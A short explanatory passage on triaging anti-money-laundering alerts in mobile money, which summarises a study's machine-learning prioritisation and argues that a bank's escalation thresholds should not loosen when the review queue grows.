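*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes an extreme hypothetical scenario in which simple rules raise about 533,000 alerts a day. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take nearly 30,000 analysts working six productive hours a day, so staff would have to pick cases arbitrarily. A machine-learning model cuts the number to about 255, which 12 to 14 analysts can handle, by picking out the alerts most likely to involve laundering. The study doesn't present the model as a way to find most of the laundering.

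A bank's threshold for escalating doubtful cases should not move with its workload, because the bank would then clear the most people on sanctions lists on its busiest days. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust when its customer-service agents escalate if it is short of staff, but the worst result there may be a lost reservation.

When the queue passes a set length, the bank should keep the escalation threshold unchanged. It can instead move staff from other work, pay for overtime or stop accepting new high-risk customers for a while. It can also look for escalations that investigators resolve in a minute with a record the agent could have fetched, since these take time from the cases that need a person.
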